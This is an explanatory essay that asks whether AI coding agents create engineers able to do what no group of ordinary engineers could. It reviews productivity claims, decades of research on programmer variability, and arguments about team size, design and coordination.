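# Do AI tools create engineers who can do what no group of ordinary engineers could?

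## What is claimed, and what would count as showing it

Programmers have long spoken of the "10x engineer", someone who produces ten times as much as a colleague. Since 2025 some technologists have argued that AI raises the figure to 100 or more. The strongest version of the claim is that AI tools let a few exceptional engineers conceive and build software that no team of ordinary engineers could, however large. If that is true, a company short of exceptional engineers can't make up for it by hiring more ordinary ones, as it could if AI only made good engineers faster.

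### The work and the tools

Besides writing code, software engineers work out what a program should do, decide how to divide it into parts, test it, review one another's changes, release it, and repair it for as long as anyone uses it. Most teams share changes as pull requests, which are sets of code changes submitted for review. A colleague reads the pull request and may ask for revisions before merging it into the project. Each pull request contains one or more commits, which are saved steps in the project's history. Some claims about productivity rely on counts of pull requests or commits because both are easy to count, but neither has a standard size, and a single pull request can correct a spelling mistake or replace a payment system.

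Repair work on software never really stops. Daniel Stenberg works on curl, a program for moving data across networks. In November 2026 he reported that the curl project had merged more than 300 commits and fixed a little over 200 bugs in a little over three weeks, while other people were using AI tools to translate its 185,000 lines of code into another programming language. The programmer and blogger Simon Willison (2026) reproduces the passage. The translations had none of those fixes.

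So a tool that speeds up typing does not speed up the whole job by the same factor. In 2025, Willison estimated his own gain at two to five times on the parts of his job that consist of typing code, which he called a small portion of the whole. Suppose typing takes a fifth of the week and becomes five times faster. The week's work then takes 0.8 + 0.04 = 0.84 of a week, a 19 percent gain in speed. A much larger gain would require the tool to take over some of the other work as well.

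Older AI coding assistants suggest code while a person writes it. Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI who later led AI work at Tesla, still preferred this kind of tool in October 2025. In an interview excerpted in *Andrej Karpathy on LLM cognitive deficits*, he described going to the right place in a file, typing the first few letters, and letting the assistant fill in the rest.

A coding agent carries out a whole programming task with little human input. A language model writes some code, other programs compile and test it, and any error messages go back to the model, which tries again. The forum post *Are We In A Coding Overhang?* quotes an example from Boris Cherny, who created the coding agent Claude Code at Anthropic. Claude Code had a fault that made it use more and more memory. Cherny began to hunt for it by hand with a diagnostic program. A coworker instead asked Claude to take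 a snapshot of the memory and look for things that should not be there, and Claude found the fault and submitted a pull request at the first attempt.

Agents became dependable rather suddenly. In *The last six months in LLMs in five minutes*, Willison (2026) dates the change to November 2025, when they went "from often-work to mostly-work". *November Inflection* (2026) is a first-person account by a programmer with almost four decades of experience who stopped writing code by hand at about that time. Karpathy said of agents in October that "they just don't work", but by December he was leaving about 80 percent of his coding to them, according to The Decoder's *Former Tesla AI chief Andrej Karpathy now codes "mostly in English"*.

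The agents still needed supervision. One of Karpathy's agents, working on an app that sold credits, matched each payment to a customer by email address. People often pay with one address and log in with another, so some customers would have lost their money. The code ran, but it took a person who understood the product to see that the design was wrong.

### Where the numbers come from

Edwin Chen, the founder of Surge AI, defended the figure of 100 in July 2025 on a podcast, 20VC's *Surge CEO & Co-Founder, Edwin Chen* (2025), by multiplying smaller figures. He said that some engineers write code two or three times as fast as others, some put in two or three times the effort, and some gain another factor of two or three by losing less time to distractions. An engineer with all three advantages reaches a factor of 10. (Three factors of 2.15 are enough; three factors of 3 would make 27.) Chen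 then multiplied by the effect of AI to reach 100, which implies that AI contributes a further factor of about 10. He added that AI favours people who already have the ideas. Surge's customers include the largest AI developers, so Chen is not a disinterested witness, but his argument can be judged on its merits.

Multiplying the factors is right only if they are separate, and they may not be. Effort and freedom from distraction both come down to hours of concentrated work, so Chen may have counted some of the same hours twice. The AI factor is a more serious problem. If an agent writes the code, its user's typing speed and memory for commands hardly matter. AI would then replace the first factor instead of multiplying it, for fast and slow coders alike, leaving an advantage of 2.15 × 2.15, or about 4.6. So on Chen's own figures, the gap between engineers could shrink. The remark about ideas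 might rescue the argument, but it is the only part Chen did not quantify.

Karpathy has used "10x" for at least two different comparisons. In December 2025, in a post that *Are We In A Coding Overhang?* also quotes, he compared his current abilities with his potential, writing that "I could be 10X more powerful" if he put the available tools together properly. On 26 January 2026, in *A few random notes from Claude coding quite a bit last few weeks*, he used it to compare engineers with each other. He asked what would happen to "the ratio of productivity between the mean and the max engineer", and answered, "It's quite possible that this grows a lot."

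Even that ratio depends on whom the best engineer is compared with. A reader in the forum thread that bigwheels started about the post objected that the original 10x, which goes back to a 1968 experiment, compared the best programmer with the worst, not the average. If four engineers produce 1, 4, 5 and 10 units of work in a month, the best produces ten times as much as the worst but only twice as much as the average.

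In the January notes, Karpathy found the speed-up hard to measure and thought it might be the wrong thing to look at: "So certainly it's speedup, but it's possibly a lot more an expansion." He saw an expansion because he could now write programs that had not been worth the trouble before and work on code that he had lacked the knowledge or skill to touch. Economists would say that he had partly replaced his old tasks, the work he would have chosen without AI, with new tasks, the work he chose once he had it.

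By the spring Karpathy was going further. At an investors' event, dated 20 April in Sequoia's *AI Ascent 2026* (2026), he said that people who are very good at working with agents "peak a lot more than 10x", as quoted in Dubach's *Karpathy's Software 3.0 Playbook*. In the edited transcript, *Sequoia Ascent 2026 summary* (Karpathy, 2026), he starts from the old 10x engineer, a ratio between people, and then says that 10x is not the speed-up people can gain, a ratio between a person and their earlier self. We can't reliably infer one ratio from the other, because if everyone gained a factor of 50, the ratios between people would stay the same.

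### Three readings

These statements combine at least three claims, and different evidence bears on each. Uplift is the factor by which AI raises a person's productivity. It can be measured in time (the same work in fewer hours) or in value (better or more useful work in the same hours), and the two measures can differ a good deal. *How I became a 5x engineer with Claude Code* claims an uplift of about 1.5 in time, and of three to five once the quality of the code is counted.

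Start with an ordinary engineer who produces 1 unit without AI and an exceptional one who produces 10.

On the first reading, the **uniform speed-up**, AI makes all engineers faster by about the same factor. If that factor is 3, an ordinary engineer who produced 1 unit of work now produces 3, and an exceptional engineer who produced 10 now produces 30. The ratio is still 10, so ten ordinary engineers still match the exceptional one if their work can be added together. An observer would see more software, but the same ratios between engineers' output.

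On the **widening gap** reading, AI multiplies the output of the best engineers by more than that of the rest. If a top engineer produces 10 units of work and an ordinary one produces 1, uplifts of 10 and 2 raise their output to 100 and 2, and the ratio between them goes from 10 to 50. Showing this would require measuring each engineer's uplift and finding that it rises with ability. Another sign would be that employers need more ordinary engineers to replace a departing star, fifty instead of ten in this example.

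The **new-class claim** is that an exceptional engineer with AI can produce things that no group of ordinary engineers could, however large. This difference can't be expressed as a productivity ratio. Evidence for it would be a piece of work on which adding more ordinary engineers stops improving the result before it matches what the one engineer achieved.

The gap might also narrow, a possibility that the list leaves out but nobody should rule out in advance. Cherny remarked that newer colleagues, even recent graduates, sometimes use the models most effectively because they have no outdated assumptions about what the models cannot do. Karpathy himself says that "vibe coding", his name for describing a program in plain language and letting AI write it, raises the floor, while disciplined work with agents raises the ceiling. The gap can still narrow if the floor rises more than the ceiling.

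Even if every factor in Chen's arithmetic is granted, including the 10 for AI, it supports only the widening gap. One engineer would produce as much as 100 others, and it is possible to hire 100 people. The same is true of 1,000 or any other product of speeds. Some finite group can always match it, unless something stops the work of many people from adding up, such as the time they spend coordinating or a piece of thinking that can't be shared out. Chen multiplied speeds and didn't identify any such obstacle. Even the widening gap needs an extra premise, because the ratio is 100 only if the ordinary engineers don't use AI. If AI makes them 5 times faster, the ratio is 20. If it makes them 10 times faster, as it does the star, the ratio returns to 10, which is the uniform speed-up.

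A group of ordinary engineers could already have done the work Karpathy calls "expansion", although the term sounds closer to the new-class claim and in April he told his audience to ask "what couldn't be possible before?" Where a program had not been worth the trouble, the obstacle was its cost, so a group with a budget could have written it, and a group that included a specialist could have handled code that Karpathy lacked the knowledge to write. One sceptic in the bigwheels thread doubted that AI makes up for much missing knowledge, since a person who doesn't know the field can make a first attempt but will struggle to improve on it. New tasks are also not necessarily worth doing. Willison spent part of that winter having AI build a version of the JavaScript programming language inside another language, Python, and then asked whether anyone needed a "buggy, slow, insecure half-baked"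 one, which nobody did.

Neither of Karpathy's two April examples shows an engineer doing what no group of ordinary engineers could. One was a system in which a language model turns messy documents into an organised wiki and keeps it up to date. He said no conventional program could do that, and he is probably right, but a patient group of people could. The other was an app he had built that took a photograph of a restaurant menu and produced pictures of the dishes. He later saw someone get the same result by giving the photograph to Google's Gemini model with a one-line request. This capability is new, but anyone with a phone can use it, so the example provides evidence about the model but hardly any about exceptional engineers.

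### Compared with whom?

Most of the striking figures measure how fast engineers work with AI tools, not whether a group of ordinary engineers could do the same work. Fortune (2026) reports a senior Google engineer's statement that Claude Code re-created a year's worth of work in an hour. That speed is remarkable, but it is not evidence of a new class of engineer, because people had already done the work once, and a second version is easier when somebody knows what the first one looked like.

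In the podcast episode *The "100x Engineer"*, Jon Krohn presents the developer Peter Steinberger as the model of the type. Steinberger made over 6,500 commits in two months, running three to eight agents at once. Krohn works this out as roughly 210 a day, though it is nearer 107, and compares it with the few hundred commits a month that many engineering teams make. He grants that volume of code is a poor measure of quality, but he doesn't say how many people are on those teams, whether they use agents, or whether they would have built the same thing given the chance. The same questions apply to Cherny's 259 pull requests in thirty days, every line written by Claude, as does the question of who reviewed them. Some of one engineer's output can be other people's labour. A developer in the discussion of Karpathy's notes on frontpage complained of extra work from colleagues who passed a customer's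 requirements to an agent and shipped whatever came back.

To be usable, the claim must specify whether the ordinary engineers also have AI, how many of them there are, and how long they get. The table compares an exceptional engineer who has AI with the possible comparison groups.

| Opponent | What a large difference would show | Who makes this comparison |
|---|---|---|
| The same engineer without AI | That engineer's uplift | Karpathy in December 2025 |
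| One ordinary engineer without AI | Skill and AI mixed together, in unknown shares | Chen, to reach 100 |
| One ordinary engineer with the same AI | A widening gap, if the difference was smaller before AI | Karpathy in January 2026, as a question |
| A team of fixed size without AI | How many people, working the old way, one person with AI can replace | Krohn, perhaps; he does not specify |
| A team of fixed size with the same AI and the same deadline | How many ordinary engineers one exceptional engineer is worth now | None of them |
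| A group of any size with the same AI and ample time | Work that ordinary engineers cannot reach by adding people | None of them |

The new-class claim needs the last row. Everything above it is compatible with the exceptional engineer being very fast.

A fair test would give the group the star engineer's working methods as well as the same AI software. *Are We In A Coding Overhang?* suggests that the tools may already offer roughly tenfold improvements, which most people miss because they lack skill in using them. If so, part of the present gap between the star and the group comes from training, and it may close as the techniques spread.

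The group's time limit is harder to set. If the group gets only as long as the individual took, it may fail just because a hundred strangers need a month to get organised. That result would matter to a company in a race, but it would show only that groups are slow, which is a weaker finding. With unlimited time, the claim becomes nearly impossible to satisfy, since ordinary engineers who study a problem for twenty years do not stay ordinary. A sensible limit is between the two, long enough that lack of time cannot fully explain the group's failure.

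The wording of the claim implies two further conditions. If AI creates such engineers, they must fail at the same work without it; otherwise their success shows only that they are exceptional. The group of ordinary engineers must also have tried the work, since teams may have left it undone only because no one wanted to pay for it.

Nobody can test groups of every size, but researchers could give the same unsolved problem and the same agents to groups of five, twenty and eighty ordinary engineers, and see whether the results keep improving. If eighty do clearly better than twenty, a large enough group could probably match the exceptional engineer. If eighty do no better than twenty, and both fall short of what one person has done, the new-class claim starts to look plausible.

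## Measuring how much engineers differ

The number of ordinary engineers needed to match an exceptional one depends partly on how much they differed before either had AI. Researchers have been timing programmers since the 1960s. Their ratios between the best and the worst range from about 5:1 to 55:1, and much of the variation comes from differences in which programmers they compared.

### Where 28:1 came from

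In the mid-1960s a programmer usually handed in a program at the computer room and came back for the results hours later. Time-sharing let several people use one machine at once, each at a teletype that responded immediately. It cost more, and managers wanted to know whether it saved enough of their programmers' time to justify the expense. *Exploratory Experimental Studies Comparing Online and Offline Programing Performance* (Sackman, Erikson and Grant, 1966) describes the first controlled comparison of the two, which the System Development Corporation ran for the US Defense Department.

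Twelve programmers, with an average of seven years' experience, each wrote and debugged two programs. Algebra had to work out the value of equations that a user typed in, and Maze had to find the only path through a 20-by-20 grid. Six programmers debugged Algebra online and Maze offline, and the other six did the reverse. Offline, they gave written instructions to a member of staff and waited two hours for each result. Debugging time began once the program compiled without serious errors and ended when it handled a standard set of test inputs correctly. The two-hour waits counted as working time.

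Debugging went faster online, but the differences between people were larger. The slowest programmer took 170 hours to debug Algebra and the fastest took 6, a ratio of 28:1. The ratio for debugging Maze was 26:1, and the ratios for writing the programs were 16:1 for Algebra and 25:1 for Maze. Program size, running time and processor use varied less, with ratios between 5:1 and 13:1. Sackman and colleagues published these results in *Communications of the ACM* in January 1968. They concluded that one poor performer could cost as much as 5, 10 or 20 good ones, and that employers should learn to weed such people out.

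The rounder figure came from Frederick Brooks, who wrote *The Mythical Man-Month*, a 1975 book on managing software projects. The Pragmatic Engineer's *The "10x engineer"* quotes him as writing that the ratios of best to worst averaged "about 10:1".

### The corrections

The person who took 170 hours and the person who took 6 worked under different conditions. In *Programmer Variability* (1981), Dickey re-examined the original data and found that the slow one had worked offline, with the two-hour waits, and in machine language, the processor's own instructions. The fast one had worked online and in a higher-level language, which takes far less detail to express the same thing. Only eight of the twelve already knew that language. After allowing for such differences, Dickey attributed a range of only 5:1 to the programmers themselves.

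By then the larger number had spread. A panellist had repeated it at a NATO conference on software engineering in October 1968, and from there it passed into the trade press and textbooks. Lampson (1967) had objected, in the same journal issue as the first paper on the experiment, that the researchers had not considered what their numbers meant, but hardly anyone who quoted the ratio mentioned the objection.

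Prechelt (1999), in *The 28:1 Grant/Sackman legend is misleading*, made a milder correction. He got a ratio of 14:1 when he compared only people who had worked in the same mode, and 9.5:1 when he also left out those who had used machine-level code. By his reckoning, "an order of magnitude" was about right for this experiment. His main objection was to the ratio itself, which can grow almost without limit as more people are added to a study, because "somebody will always take still a little longer".

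Prechelt collected 1,491 timings of 614 people from earlier experiments and split each group by speed instead of comparing only its fastest and slowest members. The median member of the slowest quarter typically took two to three times as long as the median member of the fastest quarter. The ratio between the slower and faster halves was about 2. People's times varied more when they wrote programs than when they modified or read them. Prechelt acknowledged that the spread in industry may be wider, because most of the participants were students with similar training. He also warned that in most of the experiments some people had saved time by handing in worse work.

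Studies of professionals at their own desks found similar differences. Tom DeMarco and Timothy Lister, two consultants, had 166 developers from 35 organisations write the same program in their normal working conditions, and Prechelt calculated a ratio of 1.9 between the better and worse halves. *What do the best computer programmers have in common?* reports that in a later round, with over 600 developers from 92 companies, the best outperformed the worst by 10:1 but the median by only about 2.5:1. These ratios imply that the median developer outperformed the worst by about 4:1, so the gap below the median was wider than the gap above it.

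Differences between the developers didn't explain all of that gap. Post Status repeats the finding that the fastest quarter worked in quieter, more private offices with fewer interruptions. Good offices may make people faster, or good programmers may end up at companies with good offices. Either way, one of the fastest developers might be slower after moving to a noisy office.

### A quarrel over citations

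Steve McConnell, who wrote the programming handbook *Code Complete*, still defends the order-of-magnitude figure. In *What Does 10x Mean?*, he calls the tenfold difference "one of the most replicated results in software engineering research", and he has listed eight publications after the 1968 paper to support it.

Laurent Bossavit, a French software consultant, looked up the publications and argued in *Fact and folklore in software engineering* (2010) that the list lent scientific authority to a claim that only a couple of exploratory studies supported. He said nobody had demonstrated that programmers differ by a factor of 10, though he did not deny that they might. He noted that after forty years people still introduced the figure with "numerous studies have shown", which they no longer need to do for an established fact such as the boiling point of water. He has since withdrawn the article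 in favour of a fuller critique in a book. Guzdial, in *Is There a 10x Gap Between Best and Average Programmers?*, summarises the book's argument that the studies measured different things, such as hours in one and lines of code in another, and that nobody had replicated any of the results.

McConnell, in *Origins of 10X*, answered study by study. DeMarco and Lister had found a ratio of 5.6 among those who finished, and about a tenth of their programmers never finished at all, which in his view makes the true ratio practically infinite. Two publications on NASA projects, covering more than 150 people, gave 8.8:1 on large projects and 21.6:1 on small ones. Curtis (1981), in *Substantiating programmer variability*, had accepted Dickey's criticism of the 1968 figures and then offered data of his own, on programmers who were debugging, which he thought justified the phrase "order of magnitude".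 (There were 60 of them, by Bossavit's count. Curtis reported their times only as ranges, which makes a ratio between two extremes rather uncertain.)

Going by McConnell's own descriptions, his eight confirmations contain only three separate sets of measurements of individuals: Curtis's, DeMarco and Lister's, and NASA's. Two of the eight are NASA publications that use the same data. One is a survey of other people's studies, including a 28:1 ratio that is presumably the original figure repeated. Another consists of experience reports, and two more measure the productivity of teams, with ratios of 4.2 and 5.3. The three sets do support McConnell in that they repeatedly show large gaps between the best and the worst. But even Guzdial, who is sceptical of the whole idea, describes it as a claim about the best and the average, which is a different comparison.

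The NASA figures also show how much the ratio between the best and worst productivity depends on the worst performer. Productivity ranged from 0.9 to 7.9 on the large projects, a ratio of 8.8:1, and from 0.5 to 10.8 on the small ones, a ratio of 21.6:1. The best score was 1.4 times as high on the small projects, while the worst was lower by a factor of 1.8, so most of the increase in the ratio came from the lower worst score.

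### Good programmers and good days

If each person does a task once, a fast time may reflect a fast programmer or just a good day. William Nichols, of the Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon University, had data that could separate the two. *The Myth of Individual Programmer Productivity* (Nichols, 2020) describes his study, first published in *IEEE Software* in 2019. Between 2000 and 2006, some 3,800 people, most of them professionals, had taken courses in which they recorded the hours they spent on a series of small programs. Nichols selected the 494 who had worked in C and completed all ten assignments.

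On a single assignment, the slowest person sometimes took 55 times as long as the fastest, but the slowest and fastest people were seldom the same from one assignment to the next. When Nichols ranked all 494 participants on each assignment, the average participant's best and worst ranks were 249 places apart. All but 12 participants beat the average time at least once. Nichols attributed about half of the variation to differences between people and half to variation in each person's own performance. Even with ten timings per person, he could say with confidence only that someone in the top 5 percent belonged in the top 20 percent.

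In *Characteristics and generative mechanisms of software development productivity distributions*, Jørgensen reanalysed the same data along with three other sets. Using logarithms, he attributed 37 percent of the variation to differences within each person, and he found a share of 36 percent among 20 experienced Norwegian professionals.

The lasting differences between engineers are too large to call a myth. Participants' total effort over all ten assignments, where good and bad days should largely cancel out, still ranged from 23 to 393 percent of the average, a ratio of 17:1. Half of the participants were within a factor of two of one another, so a few people account for most of that range. Even so, an employer can learn much less about someone from one impressive piece of work than it seems.

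### Choosing what to compare

The ratio of best to worst compares two people who may both be unusual. Comparing the top quarter with the bottom quarter gives a steadier number, which helps a company judge whether careful hiring is worthwhile, but it averages the rare exceptional engineer in with others. The argument about AI depends on how that engineer compares with an ordinary one, so the natural comparison is between the best and the median. The best-to-median ratios are also the least dramatic, at around 2.5 in DeMarco and Lister's larger contest.

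Even the choice between hours per task and tasks per hour affects which programmers stand out. Suppose three programmers take 2, 4 and 8 hours over the same task. Measured in hours, the slowest stands out, because he is 4 hours from the middle programmer and the fastest is only 2. In an eight-hour day they complete 4, 2 and 1 tasks, so by that measure the fastest stands out. This explains why Nichols and Jørgensen drew different conclusions from the same data. Nichols looked at hours, saw a few very slow people, and advised managers not to put all their effort into hiring stars. Jørgensen converted the hours into productivity, saw a long tail of very fast people, and recommended careful tests to find them.

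Counting lines of code causes worse problems, because a good programmer may need fewer of them. Construx's *Individual Productivity Variation in Software Development*, an earlier post from McConnell's company, compares two spreadsheet programs from about 1990. Microsoft's team spent 50 staff-years on the 649,000 lines of Excel 3.0, and Lotus spent 260 on the 400,000 lines of 1-2-3. Measured in lines per staff-year, Microsoft's team was more than 8 times as productive. If the two products were about equally useful, however, Excel's extra lines were a drawback, yet this calculation credits Microsoft for them. Staff-years per spreadsheet would then be the better measure, and it gives a ratio of 5.2.

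Measures of value can give far higher numbers. Alan Eustace, then a vice president at Google, said that a top engineer was worth 300 times the average or more. Guzdial points out that Eustace did not mean such a person writes 300 times as much useful code, and that the value may come from business insight or knowledge of another field. Bossavit describes a programmer who would rank near the bottom if timed, because she seems to produce little while she is thinking, but whose idea then saves her team from writing some complicated features at all.

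Set exercises make comparison fair because everyone does the same task, which almost never happens on real projects. Jørgensen cites one of the few studies of ordinary work, in which a researcher named Bryan followed almost 200 programmers on one company's application for 12 years. The top quarter completed 77 percent of the tasks, so its average member was 10 times as productive as the average of everyone else. None of the exercises shows nearly as wide a gap between such large groups. The most productive programmer completed 8.3 percent of the tasks, about 16 times an equal share. But some of the programmers worked on the application only part of the time, and people could complete more tasks by working longer hours or staying for more years, as well as by working faster.

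### How the number of people changes the ratio

A calculation shows how much of the dispute could come from sample size alone. If the logarithm of productivity follows a normal distribution (a bell curve) with a standard deviation of 0.7, someone one standard deviation above the median is e^0.7, or about 2, times as productive as the median person. This distribution of productivity, called lognormal, arises when influences such as skill and motivation multiply one another, and it was one of the two that best fitted Jørgensen's data.

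In a random group of 12, the best person is on average 1.63 standard deviations above the median, and the worst is equally far below it. One standard deviation is 0.7 on the logarithmic scale, so the gap between them is 2 × 1.63 × 0.7 = 2.28, which makes the best person e^2.28, or about 10, times as productive as the worst. The best person is only e^(1.63 × 0.7), or about 3, times as productive as the median. In a group of 100, the best and worst are on average 2.51 standard deviations from the median, and the ratio between them rises to about 34.

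| Comparison | 12 people | 100 people |
|---|---|---|
| Best to worst | about 10 | about 34 |
| Best to median | about 3 | about 6 |
| Median of top quarter to median of bottom quarter | about 5 | about 5 |
| Median of faster half to median of slower half | about 2.5 | about 2.6 |

If one researcher tests 100 people and another tests 12 from the same population, the first could report a gap between the slowest and fastest person more than three times as wide, even though both measured correctly. Prechelt preferred to compare the slowest quarter with the fastest quarter, or the slower half with the faster half, because those ratios barely change with sample size.

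The real figures are a little smaller than 0.7. Jørgensen's analysis of the 494 course participants implies a standard deviation of about 0.59 for a single assignment. For a group of that size, the formula gives a best-to-worst ratio of about 36, so an observed ratio of 55:1 on one of ten assignments is not very surprising. Removing the variation between each person's good and bad days lowers the standard deviation to about 0.47. The best of 100 people would then be about 10 times as productive as the worst and about 3 times as productive as the median.

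On those numbers, about one programmer in 2,000 would consistently be ten times as fast as the median if the standard deviation is 0.7, and only about one in two million if it is 0.47. The second figure is unreliable because it extrapolates far beyond anyone in the data, and small exercises may hide differences that appear in harder work. Still, a company that believes it has several engineers ten times as good as its median engineer is probably measuring something other than speed on routine tasks, or comparing them with its worst engineers.

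### Tasks that some people cannot do

Researchers who time programmers need tasks that most participants can finish. Nichols's assignments required no special knowledge and came with instructions detailed enough for a non-specialist. Sackman and colleagues referred their programmers to a published method for solving the Algebra problem. Nobody in these studies had to think of a program that no one had thought of before, so the results can't show whether only some engineers can do that.

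Comparisons of developers' speed usually leave out people who fail the task. In one of Jørgensen's data sets, 100 professional developers attempted the same five tasks. On the easiest, 96 produced an acceptable solution. On the hardest, only 15 did, and he dropped the other 85 from the analysis of that task because they had no valid time to compare. Among the 15, a developer near the top was only 1.26 times as productive as one near the bottom. This was the narrowest spread in speed of all 21 tasks he examined, even though most of the developers could not do the task. The new-class claim is about whether engineers can do a task at all. However, the 85 had worked alone, on tasks that took those who finished less than an hour on average, and nobody tested whether several of them together, or one of them given a week, could have solved the hardest one.

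## When a group can replace one exceptional engineer

The 85 developers who failed Jørgensen's hardest task might have solved it together, depending on how the task combines people's work. In some tasks, each person's work adds to the total, and a group can easily replace an exceptional engineer. In others, only the best attempt matters, as in a competition to design a building. In a third kind, one mistake can spoil the product, so the quality of each step multiplies the quality of the rest. A group of any size may fail at the last two kinds, though less often than people who argue that groups can't replace exceptional engineers tend to suppose.

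### Adding people, and what it costs

Ten ordinary engineers who each fix one bug a day match a 10x engineer who fixes ten, if their output simply adds up. This is roughly true of a backlog of unrelated bugs, but Brooks argues in *The Mythical Man-Month* that it isn't true of most programming. Brooks, who had managed the development of OS/360, IBM's operating system of the 1960s, thought that people and months were interchangeable in picking cotton but "not even approximately" in building large programs.

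Brooks argued that adding people to a project creates two kinds of extra work, training and coordination. Training grows in proportion to the number of newcomers, but coordination grows faster. If every part of the program has to fit every other part, every pair of workers has to coordinate. A group of n people contains n(n − 1)/2 pairs, which is 45 pairs for 10 people and 1,225 for 50. Brooks concluded that adding people to a late software project makes it later, a claim known as Brooks's law.

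He didn't estimate how much time each pair loses, so suppose, for illustration, that an ordinary engineer working alone produces one unit of work a week, and that everyone in a group loses 2 percent of the week to each colleague. A group of n ordinary engineers then produces n × (1 − 0.02(n − 1)) units a week. Ten of them produce 8.2 units, and it takes 14 to match a 10x engineer. Output peaks at 13 units, with 25 or 26 people, and at 51 people nobody has any time left for work. No group of any size can therefore match an engineer who produces 20 units a week, even though she differs from the others only in speed.

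This supports the new-class claim only when the work has a deadline, because one ordinary engineer working alone for 20 weeks also produces 20 units. Brooks wrote that a manager can always plan for fewer people and more months, and that the only risk is that the product will be obsolete when it arrives.

The calculation also assumes that everyone has to talk to everyone else, which well-organised groups avoid. Corbet (2026), in *Development statistics for 6.19*, counts 2,141 developers who contributed to one release of the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system. They form about 2.3 million pairs, most of which have presumably never communicated. Maintainers look after separate parts of the kernel and collect the changes to them, so a contributor deals with only a few people. The work of training newcomers can't have been prohibitive either, since 333 of the developers were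 contributing for the first time.

### One designer

Dividing a program into parts works only if somebody has designed the parts to fit together. Brooks's second argument is that this design needs what he called "conceptual integrity", meaning that the whole system reflects a single set of ideas, so a user who has learned one part can guess how the next will behave. He considered this the most important quality a design can have, and he thought it had to come from "one mind, or from a very small number of agreeing resonant minds".

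Brooks's evidence was a mistake he made on OS/360, which needed written specifications. The manager of architecture had 10 good people and wanted ten months, three more than the schedule allowed. Another manager had 150 people, who would otherwise sit idle, and promised to finish on time. Brooks gave the job to the 150. They also took ten months, and he estimated that their incoherent design added a year to debugging. This is one manager's recollection, and the smaller team never got the chance to show that it would have done better.

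Brooks's argument is a reason to have few designers, but they need not be exceptional. Fifty ordinary engineers could appoint one of themselves as the designer and agree to follow her plan. Brooks admired Reims Cathedral because eight generations of builders had done much the same, giving up some of their own ideas to keep the original design pure. The claim that AI tools create a new class of engineer also requires that a few people design far better than everyone else and that no group can make up the difference. Brooks believed at least the first of these, and in *No Silver Bullet* (1986) he urged the industry to identify and develop great designers. If companies can develop them, though, some of the difference comes from training.

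Brooks took up Harlan Mills's proposal for a ten-person "surgical team", which lets many people work on a program that one person designs. The surgeon specifies, designs, writes and tests the program. A less experienced copilot discusses the design, and the other eight, including a tester, a toolsmith, an editor and a clerk, do the remaining work. In lecture slides on the book, Anderson (2000) counts at most 13 lines of communication in such a team, compared with 45 among ten equals. Twenty surgical teams have 200 members, but their 20 surgeons form only 190 pairs, whereas 200 equals would form 19,900. Brooks knew of only one small trial of the idea, with "phenomenally good results", which is weak evidence for organising hundreds of people this way.

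### Five Salieris

Joel Spolsky, who ran a small software company, went further than Brooks. In *Hitting the High Notes* (2005), he argued that mediocre programmers never produce anything as good as great programmers can, however long they work: "Five Antonio Salieris won't produce Mozart's Requiem." Sink (2005), in *My comments on "Hitting the High Notes"*, compared this to opera, where adding baritones doesn't help if the score calls for a high B from the tenor. David (2005), in *Why the big teams can’t hit the right notes*, concluded that the best programmers are faster and also make a different kind of software. Twenty years before coding agents became dependable, then, people were already claiming that some engineers could do what no group of ordinary engineers could, and if they were right, AI did not create this class of engineer.

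The economist Sherwin Rosen had made a related point in a 1981 paper on why a few performers earn so much. He wrote that lesser talent is often a poor substitute for greater talent. For example, most patients would pay more than 10 percent extra for a surgeon who saves 10 percent more lives. Rosen's explanation also depended on how many customers one person can serve. A recording, for instance, lets a single singer reach the whole market. Software works the same way. Spolsky pointed out that copies cost nothing, so a company can spread the cost of its best programmers over every copy it sells.

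But a program only slightly better than its rivals may take most of a market in which copies are free. An enormous income or market share can therefore come from a small difference in quality, and it doesn't show that other people couldn't have written the program.

Spolsky's data covered only speed. In a demanding programming course at Yale, the fastest students finished assignments three or four times as fast as the average student, and the hours they spent had no visible relation to their marks. He supported his claim about greatness with examples, which are weaker than they look. He credited the iPod's beauty to the designer Jonathan Ive, but Ive had a team, so the iPod shows what a group with an exceptional member can do. The Requiem supports his claim even less. Mozart died before finishing it, and Franz Xaver Süssmayr, a far less gifted composer, completed the version that orchestras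 usually play. Süssmayr worked from Mozart's drafts, so the piece illustrates Brooks's surgeon and assistants better than it does five Salieris.

Spolsky made an exception for software that companies write for their own use, which he said was "rarely important enough to justify hiring rock stars". Atwood replied in *Does Having The Best Programmers Really Matter?* that commercial products are a tiny part of the market, so the best programmers usually don't matter.

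Suppose talent follows a bell curve and a project needs someone at least four standard deviations above the average, which describes about one person in 32,000. In a random group of 1,000 people, the best averages 3.2 standard deviations above the mean, and the chance that anyone reaches 4 is about 3 percent. The best of 10,000 averages only 3.9, and an even chance of reaching 4 takes about 22,000 people. A group that succeeds this way hasn't replaced the exceptional engineer, because it succeeds only by containing one.

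A group can replace an exceptional engineer only if one of its ordinary engineers produces an exceptional piece of work. The same numbers apply if the bell curve describes separate attempts instead of people, and a large company can easily make a thousand attempts over several years. Nichols found that about half the variation in speed comes from people's own good and bad days, which makes this more plausible, although nobody has measured whether the quality of their ideas varies as much.

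The group must also recognise its best attempt, or it fails even when one of its members has the right idea. Spolsky's example was a joke by the makers of Winamp, a music player, who announced a new version with the line "Most things actually work!" He thought Microsoft's larger team could never have published it, because a larger team is more likely to include someone who finds such a line unprofessional.

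### A chain of steps

*The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development* (Kremer, 1993), named after the seals that failed on the space shuttle Challenger, models work in which a single mistake can destroy most of the value. Kremer defines a worker's quality as the share of the product's value that survives, on average, when that worker does the task. A quality of 0.95 can mean a 95 percent chance of doing the task perfectly and a 5 percent chance of ruining the whole product. The qualities of all the steps multiply, so ten steps at 0.95 succeed 60 percent of the time, while ten steps at 0.80 succeed only 11 percent of the time. A worker at 0.95 is about 1.2 times as likely to succeed as a worker at 0.80 on one step, 5.6 times as likely over ten steps and more than 5,000 times as likely over fifty.

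Kremer concluded that skilled workers would take on more complicated products, which comes closer to the claim that AI tools create a new class of engineer than any finding about speed. Engineers with a quality of 0.95 have a better than even chance of finishing a product of up to 13 steps, compared with only 3 steps for engineers with a quality of 0.80. A company of 0.80 engineers would finish a 13-step product in about one of every 18 attempts, so it might reasonably decide not to try.

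Kremer assumed that several low-skill workers cannot replace one high-skill worker, just as two mediocre chefs cannot replace a good one. His model works out the consequences of that assumption, so citing it as proof of the assumption would be circular. He argued that the consequences match broad patterns, such as rich countries specialising in complicated products, but granted that each pattern might have other causes.

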